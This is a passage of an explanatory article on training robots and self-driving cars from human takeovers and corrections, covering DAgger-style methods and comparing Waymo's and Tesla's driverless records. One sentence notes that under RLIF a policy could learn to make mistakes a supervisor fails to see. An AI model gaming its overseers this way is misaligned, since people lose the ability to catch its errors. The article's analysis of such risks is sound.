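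All these calculations assume that the system drove alone. If a person was ready to take over, a clean record gives an upper bound on the failure rate of the system and the person together. If the person takes over even once per million miles and nobody can determine what would have happened otherwise, the worst-case rate for the system alone is one failure per million miles. That is about 90 times the human death rate, and further supervised driving won't reduce it.

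### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the system makes choices without acting on them while a human does the work, and a program compares its choices with the human's. Tesla described its version in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International reported in 2018. Driving features run in the background of customers' cars without controlling them, and the company can compare these features with its existing driver-assistance system and with what drivers do. Tesla wrote that it had hundreds of thousands of cars for this purpose and could draw on billions of miles of driving.

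Shadow mode is safe because the system can't affect the car, and it can cover rare situations that a test fleet might never encounter. It also avoids one gap in takeover data, since the system keeps making choices while the human drives. According to the law firm Linklaters, developers compare those choices with the driver's partly to discover unusual cases that nobody had thought of. For example, engineers can investigate places where thousands of drivers braked but the system would have kept its speed.

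As in the bail problem, a driving log records the result of the system's choice only when the driver made the same choice. If the driver braked when the system would have swerved, the log shows that braking worked, but not whether swerving would have worked too.

Even agreement between the system and the driver can be misleading, because shadow mode is an open-loop test, which compares the system's choices with a fixed course of events. In a closed-loop test, the system's choices change what happens next. In shadow mode, a policy that steers slightly too far right at each step never leaves the lane, because the human's steering determines where the next step begins. The test therefore hides compounding errors, as well as copycat behavior, in which the policy simply repeats the driver's last action.

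Small disagreements also matter more in long tasks. Suppose a silent coding assistant agrees with a programmer on 99% of decisions, and a typical task takes 100 decisions. If the disagreements are independent, the two agree on every decision in only 37% of tasks. In the rest, the assistant would have made a different decision at some point, and everything the programmer did afterwards followed from the programmer's decision rather than the assistant's.

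A software developer can often find out what would have happened if the assistant had carried on after a disagreement. The developer copies the project as it was at that point, lets the assistant continue in the copy and runs the tests. This turns an open-loop comparison into a closed-loop one at little risk, which is rarely possible with a car on a public road. But the copy doesn't include the colleague who would have answered a question or the customers who would have used the result, so the developer has to simulate them or do without.

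## What can corrections and takeovers teach?

A takeover record, unlike a shadow-mode log, starts in a difficult situation that the system created, and it shows how a person gets out of it.

Staging failures doesn't work as well as waiting for real ones. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), an operator steered a packing robot into a failure by remote control in order to record a recovery. The developers concluded that these staged failures may not have matched the ones the policy really made, and they now recommend letting the policy fail by itself before taking over.

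### Asking the expert during training

DAgger, the method that fixed the racing program in Bagnell's account, collects the expert's answers in the situations the learner creates. The algorithm of Ross and colleagues has four steps:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
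4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

After the last round, the developer keeps whichever policy did best in testing. Let $C(\pi)$ be the total cost of a task of $T$ steps under policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert. After roughly $uT$ rounds with plenty of data in each, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon + c$$

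Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected, $c$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$, and $u$ is again the most that one wrong action can add to the cost. The cost therefore grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$ if mistakes are recoverable. The policy must also be able to match the expert in all those situations, or $\epsilon$ stays large.

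In the racing game, the software put a kart that had fallen off the track back in the middle, so no mistake could ruin the rest of a lap. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off. Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. A policy cloned from the planner often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped from some distance away and its recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the planner then supplied the actions for getting free.

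Unlike a planner, a person can't answer thousands of such questions. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out that a robot acting 20 times a second for half a minute creates 600 situations to label. Answering during the run is also difficult. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that people steer badly when the car doesn't respond to the wheel, or when control keeps switching between them and the policy.

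### Letting the human choose the moment

HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, lets a driver take over when the car seems unsafe and hand back control once it is safe. The next policy learns from the original demonstrations and from what the driver did during takeovers. The method discards the policy's own actions before and after each takeover, and keeps only a measure of how uncertain the policy was when the driver took over.

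Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. In the recorded test driving, a cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision. A policy trained with DAgger left the road once and had one collision, and one trained with HG-DAgger did neither. They caution that they recorded too little driving to draw firm statistical conclusions.

If training discards the policy's own actions, the retrained policy may behave quite differently from the last one and make new mistakes in places where nobody has taken over yet, according to Mandlekar and colleagues. Their method, intervention-weighted regression, trains the new policy to copy the robot's actions before and after each takeover as well as the human's actions during it. This keeps the new policy close to the old one, so it still reaches the places where the human showed how to continue.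 Because the robot's actions far outnumber the human's, the method draws half of each training batch from takeovers.

The experiment compared these approaches on a simulated robot arm with two tasks: inserting a rod into a ring, and putting a pod into a coffee machine and closing the lid. Operators gave 30 demonstrations to train a first policy. They then provided the same amount of human control again, either as complete demonstrations or as takeovers. The table shows the success rates.

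| Task | First policy | More demonstrations | HG-DAgger | Intervention-weighted regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rod and ring | 58.0% | 76.7% | 75.3% | 87.3% |
| Coffee machine | 52.0% | 64.9% | 69.6% | 87.5% |

With HG-DAgger, takeovers helped about as much as demonstrations on the first task and slightly more on the second. Most of the further gain came from how the new method used the data. It still reached 87.3% and 85.6% when Mandlekar and colleagues applied it to the data collected for HG-DAgger. All these figures somewhat overstate performance because they come from the best saved version in each training run.

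Intervention-weighted regression also copies the robot's actions just before a takeover, which are often the mistakes that made the human step in. Sirius, the system introduced in *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), ignores the last 15 robot actions before each takeover. These cover about two seconds, the average reaction time of its operator.

Sirius gives each kind of data a chosen share of the training. If a kind makes up a fraction $P$ of the recorded steps and should have a share $P^*$, each of its steps gets the weight

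$$w = \frac{P^*}{P}$$

Suppose the steps in a dataset are 10% takeovers, 5% robot actions in the two seconds before a takeover, 15% demonstrations, and 70% other robot actions, including those after a takeover. Sirius raises the share of takeovers to 50%, so each takeover step counts five times as much. Demonstrations stay at 15%. The two seconds before a takeover get no weight, and the robot's other actions get the remaining 35%, so each counts half as much.

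Giving takeovers more than half the weight in training made the policy worse, probably because the training data became less varied. But attempts with many takeovers were the most useful to keep. On a simulated nut-assembly task, Liu and colleagues kept 500 of more than 3,000 attempts, discarding those with the fewest takeovers first. The policy trained on these 500 did at least as well as one trained on all the attempts.

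### Treating the takeover as a penalty

All these methods assume that the human's actions are worth copying. When a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, the braking is a poor example to copy, because it would have been better to avoid the situation. But the decision to brake still shows that something had gone wrong.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the human's decision to take over as the reward for reinforcement learning. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. Training also lowers the estimated value of earlier actions that tend to lead to takeovers. The data includes the human's actions during a takeover as examples of what can happen, but the policy doesn't have to imitate them. After the takeover, the robot continues and can receive another penalty.

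This can produce a policy better than its supervisor. In a simulated hopping task, a supervisor that scored about 15, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100, was enough to train a policy that scored 108. HG-DAgger reached only 25 with an equally weak supervisor. However, the simulated supervisors decided when to take over using a separate estimate of how well the robot was doing, and that estimate could be much better than their own control of the robot. When Luo and colleagues made the estimate worse, the trained policies got worse too.

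The timing of takeovers therefore has to be informative. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, takeovers by a supervisor with a score of about 10 produced a policy that scored 64. When the takeovers came at random moments, the policy scored 28.

### Adding the robot's own experience

The robotics company Physical Intelligence trains its model π\*0.6 on takeovers, demonstrations and the robot's unaided attempts. This vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe in *π\*0.6* how the model learned to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes.

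People label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns from these labels to estimate how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. An action's advantage is the number of steps it appears to have saved. Suppose the network estimates that 100 steps remain, and 10 steps later it estimates 80. The robot has used 10 steps and is an estimated 20 steps closer to success, so the advantage is 10. If the second estimate is 120, the advantage is −30.

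The policy then trains on all the data, including failures as examples of what to avoid, with an extra input that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. The human's actions during takeovers are always marked positive, while the robot's actions before and after are marked according to their estimated advantage. In use, the policy always receives the positive mark.

Amin and colleagues consider takeovers insufficient on their own because stepping in disrupts the task, even expert operators vary in quality, and a takeover can't improve subtler things such as overall speed. They use takeovers mainly to correct large mistakes and to demonstrate behaviour the robot would be unlikely to discover. With the full method, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour in espresso making and in folding varied laundry, and failures fell by at least half. It also made espresso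 for 13 hours straight. These results don't show how much of the gain came from the takeovers.

Later developers disagree about whether takeovers should automatically be marked positive. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies the same rule to humanoid robots in shops. But *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers on humanoids as data of mixed quality, because the handover itself causes errors. The operator's hands may not match the robot's position at first, and the operator needs time to adapt.

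Guo and colleagues trained a small network to adjust a large model's movements. They take an intermediate position, copying the operator's path but not the speed, since people slow down near a target partly because remote control is awkward. When they copied the speed too, success in their soft-pad task fell from 95.0% to 77.5%.

### Learning to recover and forgetting the task

Retraining a policy on takeovers usually gives it both new data and more training. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two in simulation. They let a model fail, restored the simulation to the exact moment of failure, and had a human take over from there. Collecting 2,400 successful recoveries took 14.0 hours of human control, plus 5.4 hours to mark when each failure began.

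One copy of the model trained on nearly all these recoveries, and another trained on the model's old demonstrations for the same number of updates. Starting from 240 new failures, the first copy's recovery rate was 29.4 percentage points higher than the second's. But when the tasks started normally, the first copy's success rate was 30.0 points lower than the original model's.

Mixing demonstrations into the training reduced this loss to 16.5 points, though the model then recovered less often. With a stricter time limit, mixing only reduced the loss from 33.2 points to 30.9. Li and colleagues describe the tests from normal starts as exploratory, and one person did all the teleoperation, but the results are still a good reason to test both recovery and performance from normal starts.

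The timing of a takeover also affects what a system can learn from it. In *TimelyDAgger* (2026), experts took over a simulated drawer-opening task at one of six fixed points. The amount of expert data was the same each time, but the success rate after training ranged from 42% with an immediate takeover to 78% when the expert waited until step 80. An immediate takeover leaves the robot no time to make its own mistakes, so the recording is close to an ordinary demonstration. On a real road, waiting longer would be more dangerous.

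### Success with and without a person on call

Liu and colleagues' robots completed every task with an operator on call, because the operator rescued attempts that were going wrong. The team therefore tested the policy without the operator after each round of training. After three rounds, their system, Sirius, outperformed the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots.

*UniIntervene++* (2026), which presents a program that decides when a robot needs help, likewise reports the success rate and the share of steps under human control separately. When both are high, the human is still doing much of the work.

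On narrow tasks, a robot can learn to succeed nearly every time with a little human help. Luo and colleagues trained a real robot arm to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance. After about 20 minutes, including resets and computing, it succeeded every time. The same method reached a 95% success rate at unfolding a cloth after seven rounds.

But success on one insertion task is weak evidence of success on another. In Guo and colleagues' plug test, two hours of takeovers raised the success rate to only 53.3%. HIL-SERL, a reinforcement-learning method that had two hours of demonstrations and then practised on the robot, reached 3.3%.

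Guo and colleagues also used takeovers with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that they could not retrain. In the next prompt, they told it where the operator had taken over and handed back control. In simulation, this raised its success rate at putting a mug in a microwave from 94.8% to 99.6%, and at attaching a camera to a tripod from 0% to 50%. After two or three takeovers for the same kind of failure, that failure often largely disappeared. The model still couldn't make fine movements that require continuous correction.

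Even robots that practise by themselves may need somebody nearby. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), a robot chose which tasks to practise, and a vision-language model judged the results. The robot's success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%. It could do most of its learning without supervision, but in a typical six-hour session a person had to put the scene back in order after failures in 30 of 456 attempts.

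### What the absence of a takeover means

Most of these methods assume that a supervisor who doesn't intervene approves of the action. Guo and colleagues explicitly deem an action acceptable if the operator doesn't take over, and they train the network to keep producing it. In Luo and colleagues' method, a mistake that the supervisor misses gets the same reward as a good action, so a policy could in principle learn to make mistakes that are hard to see. Amin and colleagues' method has a partial safeguard. People also judge the final result, so an attempt that fails without a takeover still counts as a failure.

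Takeovers also reflect one person's idea of when to act. Liu and colleagues used a single operator for each experiment and warn that the results may depend on that person's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance of risk. A cautious supervisor takes over earlier and more often than a relaxed one, so policies trained on their takeovers will learn different standards.

Kelly and colleagues used such a personal threshold. Their policy consisted of several networks, and they measured its uncertainty by how much the networks' outputs differed. They set the limit at the average uncertainty in the last quarter of the takeovers, when the policy was closest to its final form. In simulation, drives that began below this limit had about a twelfth as many collisions per metre as drives that began above it. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a car could use the limit to switch to a more cautious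 controller. Even in a car without a driver, the switch would then still depend on when one particular driver had become nervous.

The reason for a takeover or correction may be unclear. In an example from *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a driver who nudges the wheel near a construction zone may want either to avoid the cones or to change lanes. Abi Nader and colleagues had a language model interpret corrections together with spoken explanations such as "Stay far from the cones!" In simulated driving and robot tasks, this reduced the error in estimating what people wanted by over 70% compared with using corrections alone.

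Finally, takeovers become rarer as the system improves, so there are fewer to learn from. In Kelly and colleagues' last round of training, HG-DAgger collected fewer human actions than planned because the policy was already avoiding trouble. If a person takes over in one run out of five, 500 runs provide about 100 takeovers. If the rate falls to one in 1,000, collecting 100 takes about 100,000 supervised runs. The most serious remaining failures may be even rarer, and someone has to stay alert through all the runs that need no takeover.

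### When the system only adjusts human commands

In the systems described so far, the robot can attempt the whole task and the human steps in. In shared-autonomy teleoperation, the human instead controls the robot remotely throughout, and a policy makes small adjustments.

Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, built such a system for work that requires great precision, such as fitting gears and threading nuts. If the human commands a movement $a_h$ and the policy, which they call a copilot, proposes an adjustment $a_r$, the robot carries out

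$$a = a_h + \alpha a_r$$

where $\alpha$ limits the size of the adjustment. (Rotations combine in a slightly different way.) The copilot learned in simulation by reinforcement learning. A simple program took the human's place there by replaying similar commands from less than five minutes of recorded human control.

In a study with 16 people, the copilot raised the success rate of beginners and helped experienced operators work faster. But it can't act alone, because it was trained to adjust a human's commands and has no access to the human's goal. Sha and colleagues chose this approach because they regard full autonomy as the harder problem.

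The recordings can still help train a system that works alone. Sha and colleagues found that demonstrations made with the copilot were better training data for imitation than those made without it. The copilot supplies only part of each movement, but the robot's combined movement is a complete demonstration that another policy can copy.

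## Did driver assistance lead to driverless cars?

Two American companies, Waymo and Tesla, now carry passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo dropped driver assistance early and worked directly on a car that needs no human driver. Tesla instead sold driver assistance to the public and planned to turn it into a driverless system by learning from its customers' driving.

This comparison is a poor natural experiment. In a natural experiment, circumstances rather than researchers give similar groups different treatments, but here there are only two companies, and they differ in sensors, maps, software and caution as well as in data.

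### What Google saw its employees do

In autumn 2012, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, asked employees from outside the project to try a driver-assistance system for motorways on their way to work. The volunteers drove to the motorway themselves, settled into a lane and switched the system on. They had signed a promise to watch the road the whole time, and they knew a camera was filming them.

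Google reported in 2015 that the volunteers found their commutes less tiring but soon stopped paying attention. While the car was travelling at 65 miles per hour, one of them turned round to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that others had napped or put on makeup. Google gave up the assistant and concentrated on cars that would never need a passenger to take over.

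The test examined people's attention, not whether their driving would have made good training data. But it does confirm that a driver who doesn't take over may not be watching.

Waymo kept using human supervision after it dropped its driver-assistance system. Trained operators sat behind the wheel for nearly all the driving that Schwall and colleagues analysed. Both companies therefore have logs of supervised driving, but Waymo's come from employees whose job was to watch the road, while most of Tesla's come from customers making their own trips.

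### Waymo's "false summit"

In August 2026, Waymo published *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. The last lesson is that nothing can replace experience of driving with no human in the car. Waymo calls improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone "a false summit", meaning a point that climbers mistake for the top of a mountain. Its reason is that driving alone reveals new situations "that humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over".

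For example, if a passenger leaves a door open, a test driver will close it and nobody will record a problem with the automation, but an empty car needs another way to get the door closed.

But the post doesn't compare a system trained on supervised driving with one trained without it. The lesson also can't apply to a company's first driverless trip, because until then all its experience comes from supervised driving, closed courses and simulation. Waymo itself recommends closed courses and closed-loop simulation. A weaker claim is more plausible, that supervised driving can help prepare a system for its first trips alone but some problems appear only afterwards.

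Waymo's strongest evidence is its safety record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver in the five metropolitan areas that its analysis covers. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. An earlier Waymo analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, found 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

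These are the company's own calculations, but an outside study's findings are consistent with them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. Human crash statistics come from police reports, but companies with driverless cars must also report many smaller incidents to the regulator, NHTSA. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found that only 22% clearly or possibly qualified.

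On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. The study still relied on Waymo for the mileage data.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars drive well alone. But the record results from everything the company does, so it can't show how much of the success came from avoiding driver assistance.

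### Tesla's plan to learn from its customers

Tesla explained its strategy to investors at its Autonomy Day in April 2019. Andrej Karpathy, then the company's senior director of AI, argued that a capable enough neural network could learn to drive from "a very large, varied dataset of all the weird things that can happen" (quoted in Miller, *Seeing Like a Sedan*).

Customers' cars were to supply that dataset through what Karpathy called a "data engine". Engineers would find situations the system handled badly, collect similar examples from the cars, train a better network on them and send it to the cars, and could then repeat the process. Tesla could also use shadow mode to look for unusual cases.

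In 2019, Tesla had data from over a billion miles driven in cars equipped with Autopilot, its basic driver-assistance system. Waymo had data from about 10 million miles. Tesla expected its lead to grow because its cars were cheaper to equip, which would put more of them on the road to collect data and improve the product. According to Miller, a Waymo car might have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's cameras added perhaps $2,000 to the price of a car.

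Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted at the event that over a million Teslas would have complete self-driving features by the middle of 2020. That did not happen, but Tesla did sell a more advanced assistant called Full Self-Driving, or FSD. It changes lanes and recognises traffic lights, but the driver still had to watch constantly. In 2024, Tesla added "Supervised" to the product's name.

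Tesla customers' cars still need a driver. FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, up 67% from a year earlier, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), an article on Tesla's financial results. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla now promises unsupervised driving in customers' cars for 2027.

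Tesla has trained its cars' networks on simulated scenes as well as data from customers' driving. Its engineers showed such scenes at a public event in 2021.

### Removing the monitors

Tesla runs its driverless cars in its own taxi service, Robotaxi. The service began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying an employee as a safety monitor, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The cars run a modified version of FSD.

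Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company. The removal took months, and on 20 August *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) still reported only that the Austin cars appeared to be operating without monitors.

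The mileage then rose quickly. In July, Tesla reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles. On 3 September, it announced that it had passed one million, and by the end of that month the total was nearly two million. Waymo says its cars drive over four million miles a week, so they cover that distance in about half a week.

*Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that by September, Tesla was operating without monitors in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. In the San Francisco Bay Area, California's rules still required a monitor in every car. Tesla did not publish the mileage for each city, so its total doesn't show how much of the driving was on easy roads.

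In July, Tesla's head of AI said that the first 380,000 miles had passed with "zero notable incidents", according to Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Suppose this meant no crashes at all. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate would be

$$\frac{3}{380{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{127{,}000}$$

or one crash per 127,000 miles. American drivers have about one reported crash per 526,000 miles, according to the figures that Kalra and Paddock used. Even a perfect record over that distance would therefore be compatible with a crash rate four times the human one.

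Two million driverless miles are still far too few to compare the death rate with that of human drivers. Even if nobody has died in those miles, the rate could be as high as 150 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 140 times the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo has driven 270 million.

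### What the crash reports show

Tesla's reports to NHTSA include about three driverless crashes a month from May to July, so its July statement depended on what it considered notable. The table compares the period when every car had a monitor with the driverless miles through the end of September. The ranges show how much the results could vary by chance, assuming that crashes happen independently.

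| | Monitor on board, June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Driverless, 22 January to end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | About 800,000 (estimate) | Nearly 2 million |
| Reported crashes | 14 | 24 |
| Miles per crash | 57,000 | 83,000 |
| 95% range for miles per crash | 34,000 to 105,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |

The figures for the monitored period come from Fortune (2026), and the driverless figures come from Motorhead. The crash rate per mile did not rise after the monitors left. But the ranges overlap widely, and both the software and the cities changed between the two periods, so this doesn't show that the monitors made no difference.

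Motorhead points out that driverless crashes surged in late summer, with nine in August and six in September. But mileage grew even faster. The nine crashes through the end of July happened over somewhat more than 380,000 miles, or about one per 45,000 miles. The next 15 happened over roughly 1.5 million miles, or about one per 100,000. The cars may have improved with experience of driving alone, as Waymo's lesson would predict, but with so few crashes the difference could also be due to chance.

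Comparing Tesla's cars with human drivers is harder. Fortune notes that, by Tesla's estimate, an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. At that rate, a human would have had three or four crashes over the monitored distance, while Tesla's cars had 14. But Tesla must report incidents that many drivers would never mention.

Teoh and colleagues found that 22% of crashes involving Level 4 vehicles were serious enough for a police report, which allows a rough correction. If the same share applied to Tesla's 24 driverless crashes, about five would have been that serious, or one per 380,000 miles. This is somewhat worse than the human figure of one per 526,000 miles. But with only five crashes, the true rate could easily be better than the human one or several times worse. Tesla's share may also differ from that of Level 4 vehicles in general.

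A crash's injury category can reveal little about what happened. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a September case from Dallas that the official data lists as a minor injury with hospitalisation. The car had driven over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and one of the two passengers later claimed to have sought medical care.

Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight crashes in two months. But Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* says that only four of them happened during driverless taxi work, all at about 8 km/h or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed trials with test drivers.

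Tesla kept the descriptions of its crashes confidential until May 2026, so outsiders could not judge who was at fault. Releasing them mostly helped the company. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), in most of the crashes an inattentive human driver had run into the Tesla from behind or sideswiped it.

In September 2025, a Tesla in Austin turned into the entrance of a car park and hit a metal chain at 6 miles per hour. Eight months later, another Tesla did the same in Dallas at 5 miles per hour. The data engine is supposed to fix this kind of failure by finding similar examples and training the network on them. Two cases are too few to judge the data engine by, and a thin chain may be hard for cameras to see however many examples the network has learned from.

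Official data aren't enough to determine how large or difficult the service is. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many cars they operate or how far they drive, so every rate above divides a count from government data by a mileage figure from the company or an outside estimate. A company can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential whether a car was within its intended operating conditions when it crashed.

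To judge the value of supervision, it would be most useful to compare FSD with a customer at the wheel to the same software driving alone. NHTSA's crash-reporting rules prevent that comparison too. Companies must report driver-assistance crashes only if they involve a death, an airbag deployment, a trip to hospital or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For driverless systems, they must also report some crashes that only damage property.

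Crash reports also miss bad driving that doesn't cause a crash. In October, NHTSA opened *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), a review of a petition about Tesla's robotaxis that included three videos as evidence. NHTSA will use the review to decide whether to grant the petition, and opening it does not confirm the allegation.

### Help from a distance

A human may still drive a car remotely when nobody is on board. In May 2026, a Tesla in Houston stopped on a dead-end road and needed help. A remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope and into a hidden tree stump at 2 miles per hour. Two earlier cars had monitors on board when they needed remote help. In July 2025, an operator drove one over a kerb into a metal fence, and in January 2026 another operator drove the other into a construction barricade.

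Motorhead later counted five crashes with a remote operator driving, three of them after Tesla began removing monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five, so that field in its reports does not reliably show who was driving.

Crash reports include only collisions, so they can't be used to work out how often remote driving leads to one. Electrek still finds it revealing that every case of remote driving in the reports ended in a collision. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators drive remotely, so nobody outside the company can tell whether five crashes came from ten remote drives or ten thousand.

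In a February 2026 letter to a US senator, Waymo wrote that it had never used remote driving. Its remote staff only give advice when a car requests it, and the car can accept or reject that advice. The one exception is a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stuck car forward at 2 miles per hour, but Waymo wrote that nobody had used it outside training. Motorhead searched more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, and found none that described a remote operator driving.

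This difference affects what counts as a driverless mile. If a human can remotely steer the car out of a dead end, the company can start a driverless service before the system has learned to do so by itself. A safe service with frequent remote driving would therefore be weaker evidence that supervised data had prepared the system to act alone.

### Other differences between the companies

The table lists the main differences that make it hard to attribute the results to data.

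| | Waymo | Tesla's robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Work on self-driving | Since 2009 | Self-driving hardware in all new cars since 2016 |
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses | Cameras only |
| Maps | Detailed maps, continually updated | Musk called such maps a mistake in 2019 |
| Software | Large models, plus a separate system that checks each planned path | One network that turns sensor data into steering commands |
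| Driverless miles | Over 270 million by June 2026 | Nearly 2 million by September 2026 |
| Remote staff | Advise the car | Sometimes drive it |

Sensors are probably the most serious confounder. Miller describes two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot hit the side of a white lorry crossing the road. Investigators found that the cameras had failed to detect the lorry against a bright sky. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating four FSD crashes in sun glare, fog or dust. More customers' driving recorded with the same cameras might help if the lorry is faintly visible in the image, but it won't help much if the lorry doesn't appear at all.

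Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that AI "can only make sense of what it sees". Waymo reports that its models' perception was much better with all three kinds of sensor than with any of them removed. Tesla argued in 2019 that people drive with their eyes alone, so a car with cameras and a good enough neural network should be able to as well. Both arguments are about hardware and offer little evidence on whether supervised driving provides good training data.

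Which roads the cars use also matters. Miller puts Tesla's service area in Austin in late 2025 at about 245 square miles. When Tesla started in Dallas and Houston in 2026, its service areas there were tiny, according to Electrek, and as of July its cars had not used faster roads without somebody on board. A tracking website counted roughly 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston that summer. In October, NHTSA estimated that Tesla had 1,000 robotaxis, though they may not all have been carrying passengers every day.

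Each company decides how much evidence it needs before removing the human, so the date of its first driverless ride depends on its tolerance for risk as well as on how well its system drives. Waymo's extra checking system may also prevent crashes that its main model would otherwise cause, so a mediocre model with a good safety check could have a better record than a good model without one.

Both companies also have money at stake in the explanation. Thirumalai said Waymo published its ten lessons to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut to self-driving. As Axios points out, the standards Waymo recommends would favour a company with years of driverless experience. Tesla benefits from belief in such a shortcut, since it sells FSD subscriptions and promises that customers' cars will one day drive themselves.

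### What the two routes show about data

Driver assistance led to driverless cars at Tesla, though on a small scale and with remote human help. Tesla's robotaxis run a version of the software that its customers supervise, and they have driven nearly two million miles without anyone on board. Supervised driving can therefore contribute to a system that works alone. But Tesla also used simulation and its own monitored taxis, so the record doesn't show how much customers' driving contributed.

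Having more data from supervised driving did not put Tesla ahead of Waymo. In 2019, Tesla had about 100 times as many miles as Waymo, yet Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, more than five years before Tesla began removing its safety monitors. Better sensors or maps may explain Waymo's lead, so Tesla's data could still have been valuable. But the prediction that a huge fleet would soon produce a driverless car using only cameras was wrong, even though Tesla's fleet drove billions more miles.

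Waymo's success shows that a developer doesn't need customers to supervise the system, but trained operators still accompanied Waymo's cars for years. Neither company offers an example of a car that learned to drive alone without people first watching it on public roads.

The stuck Teslas partly support Waymo's claim that supervision hides problems. A customer whose car stops on a dead-end road turns it round, and the log records an ordinary takeover, with no sign that an empty car would have been stranded. But two of the three stuck cars that Electrek describes had monitors on board. Developers may therefore be able to discover some of these problems before they remove the human, if the person in the car waits for the system or remote staff to solve the problem instead of taking the wheel.

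To measure the value of customers' data, a company would have to train two versions of its software for the same car, one with customers' logs and one without, and compare how they drive alone on the same roads. Tesla is well placed to do this because it has both the logs and a driverless fleet.

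## Can practice in simulation supply what human driving records lack?

Records of good human driving contain few mistakes or recoveries, and they can't show what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. In a simulator, a policy can make mistakes safely and learn from the results. Waymo and Tesla both train their cars partly in simulation. To find out whether simulated practice helps, developers need to test the policy while it is driving.

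### A good score without cameras

Many researchers have tested driving policies on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. Each policy plans a path for the next three seconds, and its main score is the average distance between that path and the one the human driver took. This is an open-loop test because the policy's plan doesn't change what happens next in the recording.

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a simple network that planned without camera or laser data, using information such as the car's speed and recent path. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of systems with cameras. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the recent path because a human driver had produced it. Their network received only the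 car's speed, acceleration and heading, and a command for where to go. They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two leading camera-based systems.

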